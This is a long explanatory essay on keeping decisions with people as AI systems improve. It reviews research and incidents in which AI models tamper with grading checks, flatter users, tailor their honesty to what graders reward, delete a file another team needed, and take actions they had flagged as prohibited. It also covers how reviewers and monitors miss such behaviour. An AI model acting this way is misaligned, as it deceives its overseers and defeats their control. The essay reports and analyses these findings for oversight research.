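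In the same discussion, Christiano argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. An inspector as capable as the manipulator should therefore notice the manipulation, and could explain the error to the person at risk. Another reader objected that this might fail for moral and philosophical questions, where neither the person nor the inspector may have a reliable way to find the mistake. The same difficulty would affect a government that asked AI systems which of two incompatible policies was fairer.

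The story assumes that the harm cannot be explained and that no better way of inspecting AI systems arrives in time. Christiano called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations. He thought events would probably become incomprehensible eventually, but that AI systems were more likely to have time to help solve the problem first.

The story also depends on people going ahead with plans they cannot evaluate. A delegation limit can prevent this by requiring reviewers to reject any plan that nobody can explain to them, but this would also block good plans that are just as obscure.

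### Does training raise approval faster than quality?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure this directly by training small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paying 45 people to judge the results. The reviewers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the models' output after RLHF, although correctness barely improved.

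The reviewers also became worse at spotting errors. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The later programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on simple tests, which the programs often passed. On the reading task, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing made-up evidence.

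These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims, though they concede in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that their own evidence is not comprehensive. The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. At most they illustrate what careful reviewers face after a model has trained on a badly flawed reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and those models misled reviewers far less often.

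A more recent paper, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), measured persuasion instead of approval. It found that training a model on persuasive text made it better at changing people's attitudes, but a further stage of preference training had no detectable additional effect. This is evidence against the idea that all preference training makes models more persuasive, though it doesn't show whether reviewers would approve more wrong answers.

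There is better evidence that approval and accuracy can conflict. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to be agreeable to different degrees, and gave the last no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers, the version told to prioritise accuracy scored 81.9%, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

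Nearly 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. A developer who trained on satisfaction would therefore have a reason to move away from the version that best withstands pressure. But this incentive may be limited, because the agreeable versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. The experiment involved no training. It also doesn't show that people prefer factual errors, because they were rating conversations about opinions and emails.

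OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

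In this case the experts disagreed with the usual measures of approval, and the experts were right. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The public also noticed within days, because flattery is easy to recognise once many people compare their experiences, whereas the harm in Christiano's story is much harder to see.

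Training may also teach a model to pursue the approval of whatever grades it, even against the wishes of its users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this in several versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. If f is the style in question, the measure was

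grader gap = (how often the model uses f when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses f when the other authority prefers it).

A model that uses the style 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the average gap stayed small.

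The late version's honesty also depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, and then could not finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which the documents had taught it that graders reward, honesty or finishing the task. A system like this might be candid with a reviewer only while it expected candour to be rewarded. However, these versions had not had safety training, so the results may not apply to released models.

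### Cheating on tasks

Automated checks can replace the reviewer in training, but models learn to get round them too. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for solving programming problems but left it able to tamper with the check on its answers. In every run, the model learned to tamper with the check within about 100 training steps, and it ended up cheating 79% of the time in the test environment.

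In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 commercial and open models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

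The share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so rates vary within a company as well as between companies. Given this wide range, training capable models doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

The tracker doesn't show why a given model cheats. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, when developers reward them for passing a check. That fits the Qwen experiment, but the tracker's scores alone can't confirm it. The scores also don't measure whether a human reviewer would have been fooled, and a deleted file is easy to recognise as a mistake once somebody looks for it.

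Low scores also need careful interpretation. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat each day. At 0.8%, an agent with 500 such chances a day would still cheat about four times. Højmark and colleagues add that a model may do well on safety tests because it seeks the grader's approval. The tracker contains no evidence that this explains GPT-6.2 Astra's score, but the score can't rule it out.

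### Giving the reviewer something else to judge by

Reviewers can judge both a result and how the system reached it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to search the full record of each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. A reviewer who saw only the final answer could have missed this. AISI treats its cheating figures as minimums because the monitor may overlook some cases.

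Judging the process works only if the reviewer or monitor understands the steps. Using those judgements in training also teaches the system to produce reasoning that looks good. Højmark and colleagues note that models can already act on beliefs about a grader without stating them. The hospital would learn more from its agent's reasoning if the developers used the records to find problems but did not reward the agent for how the records read.

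Measurements that the system does not control are harder to game. For example, nothing the agent writes can change the force needed to tear a glove in the independent strength tests suggested earlier. Programmers similarly hide some tests from a coding agent. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests detected only slightly more cheating than an AI judge did alone, because the judge was already highly effective in clear cases. An outside measurement is most useful when it covers something that neither a person nor an AI judge could learn by reading the system's work.

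In Christiano's story, extra sensors only delay the failure, partly because people can judge a new sensor only by something they already know how to measure. Real improvements come from people anticipating new problems, which they do far too slowly by the end of the story.

Developers can also penalise a system when later facts overturn an earlier verdict. Suppose an agent gains 1 point for a fraudulent order and loses 50 if the fraud is discovered. It then gains on average only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. This would deter most clumsy frauds, but the agent could still gain from frauds that almost nobody discovers, or by making discovery less likely. The story includes penalties of this kind, which delay the failure but don't prevent it. Such penalties are most useful when the facts come out without the system's help, as when a glove tears in a nurse's hand, and when there is still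 time to repair the damage.

### AI help for reviewers

A reviewer who cannot evaluate a plan alone may be able to do so with AI help. Some of the best evidence comes from a July 2026 study of American courts, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues). If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can decide for the plaintiff by default. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments a year in debt cases, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The study audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10%, the plaintiff should have received less money.

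Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and quotes the evidence for its recommendation. Software confirms that each quote appears in the case files before a reviewer sees it. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. The largest gains came where students had to search many pages for a fact. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment and the legal time limit rose from 78% to 88%.

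Students with the assistant still showed automation bias, sometimes accepting a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements, they did better than either unaided students or the assistant alone. The students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, so the court's own staff might benefit more or less.

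The study's conditions were favourable because checking a quotation is much quicker than finding it, and because the standard for a correct decision came from outside the assistant. California law set the requirements, and the researchers tested the assistant against labels from trained annotators, not by whether reviewers liked its advice. The study therefore supports AI help for decisions with checkable facts, but it has little bearing on a plan whose harm nobody can recognise even with the evidence in front of them.

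Even in court, a citation shows that a document contains a statement, not that the statement is true. Suppose debt buyers trained AI systems to write filings that courts accept. A false payment date in a filing could then be quoted accurately and satisfy both the assistant and the reviewer. To catch it, the court would need evidence from outside the filing, such as a bank record or the debtor's version of events.

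### When a reserved decision still protects

When a system has been trained to win approval, leaving the final decision to a person protects against it only if the reviewer has information or a standard that did not shape its training. In the earlier example, the agent had learned to propose 20 harmful orders in every 100, and the manager approved them all. A second manager with the same habits would approve them too, but a laboratory test that caught half of them would stop 10, however good the agent had become at satisfying managers.

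This protection can disappear if the developers start to train the agent on the laboratory's results, because the agent will then learn to choose gloves that pass the test. Nurses benefit if the test measures everything they need. But if some gloves pass when new and crack after a month in storage, the agent may learn to buy those, and the test will no longer reveal the problem.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. The hospital could do the same with some of its checks and replace them from time to time, but it couldn't then use their results to improve the agent. Even with private checks, a hospital that rejects agents until one passes is still selecting for whatever passes, though more slowly.

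## What limits cost and how competition wears them down

When a hospital keeps purchasing decisions with people, orders take longer, some are worse than what the AI agent would have chosen, and the hospital has to pay the people who decide. A rival that lets its agent decide everything avoids these disadvantages, at least until something goes wrong.

### Delay

Suppose a company takes 100 hours to design a product, and 5 of those hours are decisions it has reserved for people. AI does the other 95 hours of work 50 times faster, in 1.9 hours. The design now takes 6.9 hours, so the company works 14.5 times faster. If people needed only 1 hour, the company would work about 34 times faster, and with no human decisions it would work 50 times faster.

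In general, if human decisions make up a fraction h of the original time and AI does everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer.

| Speed-up of the delegated work | Overall, with 5 human hours | With 1 human hour | With none |
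|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50 times | 14.5 times | 33.6 times | 50 times |
| 500 times | 19.3 times | 83.5 times | 500 times |

With 5 human hours, the company can never work more than 20 times faster than before, however good the AI becomes. Compared with having no limit, those hours make it 31% slower in the first row and 96% slower in the last. The same limit therefore slows the company by a larger percentage every time AI gets faster.

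The limit never adds more than five hours of work. That hardly matters for a product that customers will use for ten years, but it matters a lot if speed decides who wins. In the last row, a rival without the limit could finish about 26 designs in the time the company takes to finish one. Five hours of decisions can also stretch the design to a week if they require meetings on five different days.

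Human decisions delay a project proportionally less when much of it is physical work that AI can't speed up. Suppose 60 of the 100 hours are construction. Five hours of human decisions would then lengthen the project from 60.8 hours to 65.7, or by 8%. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that even if an AI agent could draw a perfect factory blueprint in five minutes, building the factory would still take months or years, so a week or a month of human review would barely affect when it opens.

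Research and analysis are not slowed in this way. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster estimates that AI can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. If a week is 40 hours, that is 80 times faster. If a person then spends two hours checking the result, the process is 16 times faster, and checking takes four fifths of the total time.

Reserving decisions for people also takes less time when those decisions are rare. A board that spends 40 hours choosing the site of a new factory adds a week to a project that lasts years. The hospital manager who signs 300 orders a day would need 50 hours a day to spend ten minutes on each.

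### Wages

The hospital could hire more managers. Seven could read all 300 orders without long waits. At $40 an hour, this would cost $2,000 a day, or about $500,000 over a year of 250 working days. If only ten orders a day needed a manager's attention, the cost would fall to about $17,000 a year. Hiring can shorten the queue, but it doesn't reduce the time needed for a single decision, or for a chain of decisions in which each depends on the one before.

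The cost gap between people and software is likely to grow. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, a human expert needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of computing power. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow labour laws that have few equivalents for AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, which could pay for subsidies to human work in key sectors. Subsidies would help cover wages but wouldn't make human decisions faster or better.

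### Whether people still decide better

Reserving a decision for a person doesn't reduce its quality if the person is the better judge. In forecasting, people were clearly the better judges until recently. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 their lead had fallen to 0.26 points. This is a statistical tie, because if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time.

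Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an organisation that picked its AI forecasters carelessly would lose accuracy by delegating. But the best systems keep improving. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against people with the best forecasting records, although it relies on human predictions from 2024.

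Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a minister choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each. AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Forecasting researchers who spoke to the blog in late 2026 thought AI was still worse at them than the top human forecasters, but had no good recent measurements.

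Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center review several models' output and decide what forecast to publish. In 2026, up to early September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength. DeepMind also beat the official forecasts at most lead times in 2025, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The Center would have had a lower average track error if it had published DeepMind's forecasts unchanged.

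But track error is itself a proxy, and it leaves out the steadiness that human forecasters protect. The Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't order an evacuation and then reverse it every six hours. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Center's operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP that specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure, which an algorithm doesn't do (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

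*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g) below whichever of the two was better alone, although in principle a person with AI advice should do better than either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations scored 0.46 above people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone where the AI was better. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction.

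The same researchers have since repeated the exercise with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analysed 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

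People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Other differences between the experiments could explain this, but if the effect is real, an organisation may lose less by leaving some decisions entirely to people than by having them approve everything the AI proposes.

People who check AI output for safety problems face the same difficulty. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With AI help, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, the researchers' methods for combining human and AI judgements did little better than the better of the two alone. However, they found that people and AI make different enough mistakes for a better method to help.

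These experiments measure how much performance is lost when people are involved, but not the protection their involvement might provide against a wrong objective. The researchers decide what counts as a good answer, so an AI system would still score well if it harmed something they didn't measure. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each mistake costs $1,000. If the AI is right 90% of the time alone and 85% of the time with a person involved, requiring that involvement leads to 500 extra mistakes and costs $500,000 a year. The requirement would still break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $50 million disaster from 2% to 1%. The company can measure the extra mistakes within a year, but it could go decades without finding out whether the requirement had prevented a disaster.

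Limits on delegation may also become more expensive over time as fewer people know how to make the decisions themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. They recommend rotating staff and making sure people keep practising the work, which means paying them to do some tasks the AI could do faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of skills to start even before a job is automated, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace.

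### Why each rival wants to loosen first

Suppose two companies share a market worth 10, and both reserve certain decisions for people. Each earns 5. If one loosens its limits, it works faster and takes 3 from the other, but its AI system's mistakes cost it 2, so it earns 6 and its rival earns 2. If both loosen their limits, neither gains an advantage and each loses 2 to mistakes, so each earns 3.

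| | B keeps its limits | B loosens them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 2, B earns 6 |
| A loosens them | A earns 6, B earns 2 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Company A earns more by loosening its limits, whatever B does. It earns 6 instead of 5 if B keeps its limits, and 3 instead of 2 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both loosen and earn 3, although each would earn 5 if both kept their limits. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

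In this game, a company that loosens its limits on delegation first takes g from its rival and expects to lose c from its own system's mistakes, so loosening benefits the company whenever g is greater than c. As AI gets faster, g tends to grow, because each hour spent waiting for a human delays more work. The visible part of c may shrink, because better systems make fewer obvious mistakes. The company's calculation leaves out harm that nobody measures or that falls on other people.

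Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about laws that require human oversight or restrict what AI may own. Following such rules often means giving up something valuable, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the rules. Companies might delegate decisions to AI even if the law forbids it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI influence will mostly be stopgaps, though perhaps important ones on the way to something more robust.

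The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and militaries might have to cut back on expensive human checks "or risk being outcompeted" (quoted in Understanding AI).

Limits can be easier to sustain than the game suggests, because real rivals face each other year after year. A company might keep its limits because it expects its rival to retaliate if it loosens them. Suppose it values each year's income at 80% of the previous year's. If it loosens secretly, it earns 6 a year until its rival notices and loosens too, and 3 a year from then on. This is worse than keeping its limits and earning 5 every year, unless the rival takes at least five years to notice. Visible limits are therefore easier to sustain than hidden ones. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a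 company that can loosen first and drive its rival out of business before the rival responds.

### Reasons to expect limits to last

Lee thinks the warning about being outcompeted "reflects a failure of imagination". Organisations could let AI agents do routine work and keep strategic decisions for people, as they already do with human employees. Agents are in some ways easier to restrict, because a company can create a separate copy for each task and give it access only to the files it needs, whereas an employee with many duties needs broader access.

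For important decisions, Lee expects organisations to keep writing a proposal and reviewing it before they carry it out. Banks, hospitals and aircraft makers could already work much faster if they cut back on reviews. They don't, because the fines, lawsuits and lost reputation from a serious mistake would outweigh the benefit of the extra speed. In terms of the game, c is already greater than g in these industries. Lee accepts that AI might push some of them to take more risks, but doesn't think it will push them to abandon human review.

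Lee also responds to the evidence that people add little accuracy, arguing that a chief executive who sees a blueprint may realise that the original instructions left out an important goal. Customers, contractors or local officials may have given her information that the AI system lacks. However capable the system is, its objective may be wrong, and a review is a chance to correct it. This is a good reason for human review even where AI is the better designer, provided that the omission is visible in the blueprint.

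The argument is weakest where execution is also fast, as in software, financial trading and computer security. Lee's examples come from companies and the professions, not from armies. Generals can deliberate before starting a campaign, but once it begins, the enemy helps set the pace. Lee also doubts that superintelligence is possible. One reader replied that restricting an agent's environment works only if the agent can't hack its way out, and that requiring approval works only if it can't persuade people to accept its plans.

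The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a technology from spreading it through the economy, which can happen only as fast as people, organisations and laws adapt. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They also think that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth using. If they are right, governments have years to establish limits before competition seriously strains those limits. Unlike electricity, however, AI can help to reorganise the work.

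### What people delegated in 2026

The National Hurricane Center is the kind of cautious institution that both arguments rely on. It began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. By October 2026, its forecasters were closely matching their predictions for Hurricane Isaias to DeepMind's, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. They forecast a Category 2 hurricane from their first advisory, when many physics-based models showed a weaker storm on a different track.

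This is quick for an agency whose mistakes can kill people, but the forecasters had good reasons. In 2025, largely because of DeepMind's projections, they had correctly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would reach Category 5 while it was still a Category 1 storm. They also compared several models before deciding which to follow. In the terms used earlier, they kept formal authority over the forecast, while much of the real authority moved to the model. Competition can't explain the change, since the Center has no rival for its official forecasts, so people may hand over influence simply because a system performs well.

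Some programmers have gone further and switched off Claude Code's approval requests. Lee found the requests annoying and often hard to understand, and gave the agent blanket permission to run many common commands. He predicts that machines will make the frequent decisions and people will keep the rare, important ones. Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes in person fits that division.

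Medicine is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it is heavily regulated and mistakes can be dangerous, yet Utah lets Nolla Health's system prescribe acne treatments. The pilot covers only a short list of medicines, though, so it is also an example of an institution starting small.

So far, Lee seems to be right about which decisions people keep, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption has held up less well. None of these cases tests what happens when leaving an important strategic decision to humans would make a company or country lose to a rival. They also show who has the final say more clearly than whether that person would ever overrule the AI.

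### What could hold a limit in place

A limit survives competition more easily if loosening it brings a smaller advantage (a lower g) or a larger loss (a higher c). Binding every rival to the same rule lowers g, because nobody can legally gain by loosening the limit first, and raises c, because anyone who tries risks a penalty. For example, airlines compete hard on cost, and autopilots do much of the flying. But no airline can undercut the others by flying a large passenger jet with one pilot, because regulators require two.

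Countries have no regulator above them, but they have sometimes agreed to common limits. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every country eventually joined. Industry helped by finding substitutes, so countries gave up relatively little, which is consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' claim about incentives. A ban on delegating military or economic decisions could require countries to give up far more.

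A rule also needs a way to catch violators. In the game, loosening alone brings a net gain of 1. If a regulator fines offenders 4 but catches only 20% of them, the expected fine is 0.8, which is less than the gain. Catching 30% raises the expected fine to 1.2, so loosening is no longer worthwhile. Arms control shows the difference inspections can make. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty still collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it.

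Limits on delegation are harder to verify than limits on missiles. An inspector can count launchers, but a human signature doesn't prove that a human made the decision. General promises, such as the American and Chinese statements about human control of military decisions, have the same weakness. Planted errors and audits could show whether reviewers are paying attention, but an army is unlikely to let a rival run such tests on its command system.

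Authorities could monitor computer chips instead. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes legal caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, with some of the enforcement built into the chips. Only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware, so governments could check compliance through the supply chain. Aguirre's main aim is to stop companies from building autonomous systems that surpass people in general, but a cap on speed would also mean that companies lose less speed by leaving decisions to humans. If it held the speed-up of delegated work to 10 times instead of 500, the five human hours in the earlier example would take away 31% of the company's potential speed instead of 96%. No government has tried this, and a country that expected to win the race would have little reason to agree.

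Liability changes c. Suppose an AI system's mistakes cost the company 2, as before, and outsiders another 4. A company that ignores outsiders will loosen its limits to gain 3. If courts make it pay even half of the outsiders' losses, its expected loss rises to 4, and it does better to keep the limits. Aguirre wants strict liability, under which victims don't have to prove negligence, for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Companies that built more limited systems would get some legal protection, giving them a reason to accept limits voluntarily.

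Lee's cautious banks and hospitals suggest liability can work, together with regulation and concern for reputation. Liability works much less well for the disasters that delegation limits are mainly meant to prevent. Suppose a company worth 2 has a 5% chance of causing harm of 100. It exposes other people to an expected loss of about 5, but its own expected loss is only 0.1 because it can't lose more than it is worth. Courts also can't assign blame for damage nobody can trace, like the drone attacks in Christiano's story, or make a country pay damages for winning an arms race.

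Compulsory insurance could solve part of this problem, because an insurer with enough money to pay for a disaster would want to prevent one. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured at a time when they often exploded. An AI insurer could similarly insist that people approve large payments, or charge more if they don't. However, it would have less data for judging the risk. Boilers usually failed one at a time, and insurers could calculate a price from the record of failures. A flaw in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers could learn little from past claims about a harm that had never happened.

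Rivals can keep limits on slow decisions without an agreement. If a month of review barely delays a factory that takes two years to build, a company that skips the review might take only 1 from its rival instead of 3. It would still lose 2 from its system's mistakes, so it would end up with 4 instead of the 5 it would have had with the review. Each company would then keep the limit out of self-interest, whatever the other did. This doesn't help with decisions that have to be fast, such as how to respond to an automated attack on a computer network. For those, caps set in advance work better than requiring approval.

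## Which decisions are worth reserving

Organisations have to choose which decisions to reserve for people because they can't reserve them all. Human decisions take time and money, rivals that skip them gain an advantage, and reviewers who face too many stop checking.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) bases the choice of whether to delegate on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth, alignment is how closely its goals match those of the person delegating, and reach is the set of actions and decision problems open to it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, people let financial advisers invest for them, despite fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about investing.

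### Delegating every decision

Suppose that Alice has a decision to make and could let her agent, Bob, make it instead. If they want the same things, only his accuracy matters. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, asked when Alice should be willing to give Bob power of attorney over every decision she might face. They proved that she should do so exactly when she totally trusts him. Total trust means that if Alice learned only that Bob's estimate of some quantity X was at least t, her own estimate would then be at least t too:

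E(X | Bob's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E is Alice's expectation. For example, if she learned that Bob expected a factory to earn at least $1 million, she would expect at least $1 million herself. The same must hold for every other quantity and every other number, and hardly anyone's judgement deserves that. As Dorst and colleagues point out, people rely on a weather forecaster for tomorrow's weather, but not for advice on whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

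The requirement is stricter still if Bob's goals may differ from Alice's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Alice should then delegate every decision only if she would agree with Bob's preferences once she learned exactly what he believes and wants. Roughly, if they disagreed about any two options, she might face a choice between just those two and regret delegating it. The proof assumes that both always maximise expected utility and that they could face a wide range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues expect the problem to be harder with real AI systems, whose goals are difficult to see.

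Delegating one kind of decision requires much less than general trust. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 50%, while Bob always says either 60% or 40%. She is sure that it will rain if he says 60% and stay dry if he says 40%. She therefore thinks he is far too cautious, and if she could hear his forecast, she would sometimes bet differently than he would. But if she has to choose between his judgement and her own 50%, she should let him handle every bet on rain. Similarly, a hospital that would never trust an AI system in general may be right to let it order gloves.

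### An agent with better information and distorted goals

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice can open it and receive what is inside, or leave it closed and receive nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so she always opens it.

Bob has an advantage because he first looks into another box and learns one value that Alice's box does not contain. But his goals are distorted. Half the time he gets 4 more than Alice does from opening the box, and half the time 3 less.

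| Value Bob rules out | What the box may contain | If he gets 4 more | If he gets 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | Opens | Leaves closed |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | Opens | Leaves closed |

When Bob gets 4 more, he opens the box whatever he has learned, so Alice still averages 24/12. When he gets 3 less, he opens it only after ruling out −5. Alice then never loses, but she misses many gains and averages 22/12. Overall, delegating gives her an average of 23/12, so she should decide for herself. If Bob had shared her goals, she would have averaged 28/12, so his information would raise her average by 4/12, but his distorted goals lower it by 5/12.

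The paper scores Alice and Bob by their losses from wrong choices minus their gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. It gives Bob's gains as 32/12, but the gains in its own table of the twelve possible cases add up to 43/12. Correcting this changes Bob's score from −11/12 to −22/12. Alice's score is −24/12, so she still does better, but by 2/12 instead of 13/12.

A small change in the decision can reverse the answer. If the worst value were −6 instead of −5, Alice would average 20/12 alone and 21/12 with Bob. She should then delegate because avoiding the worst result has become more valuable, even though Bob's goals are just as distorted as before.

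### How reach changes the answer

An AI system can do things that the person it replaces cannot, so it faces different decisions. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice can use only three boxes, while Bob can use those three and two more. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages 0.67 and Bob 1.9, because his two extra boxes contain only gains. Alice would do better with Bob even if he kept 1 from each decision. Even an agent that wanted to harm her could be worth using if its worst option were better than her best.

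Reach can also make delegation disastrous. Suppose a sixth box costs Alice 60 and pays Bob a commission. If he opens it whenever it comes up, her average falls to −8.4. If she forbids him to open it, her average is 1.6, still more than twice what she would earn alone. A delegation limit can likewise remove the dangerous part of a system's reach and keep the rest.

To set such a limit, people need to know what the system can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), which models a limit as the highest action an AI system may take, points out that tests establish only a minimum. A system that passes a test must have the ability it requires, but one that fails may be performing below its ability. An organisation therefore shouldn't leave a dangerous option open just because the system failed to use it in a test.

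### Criteria for choosing

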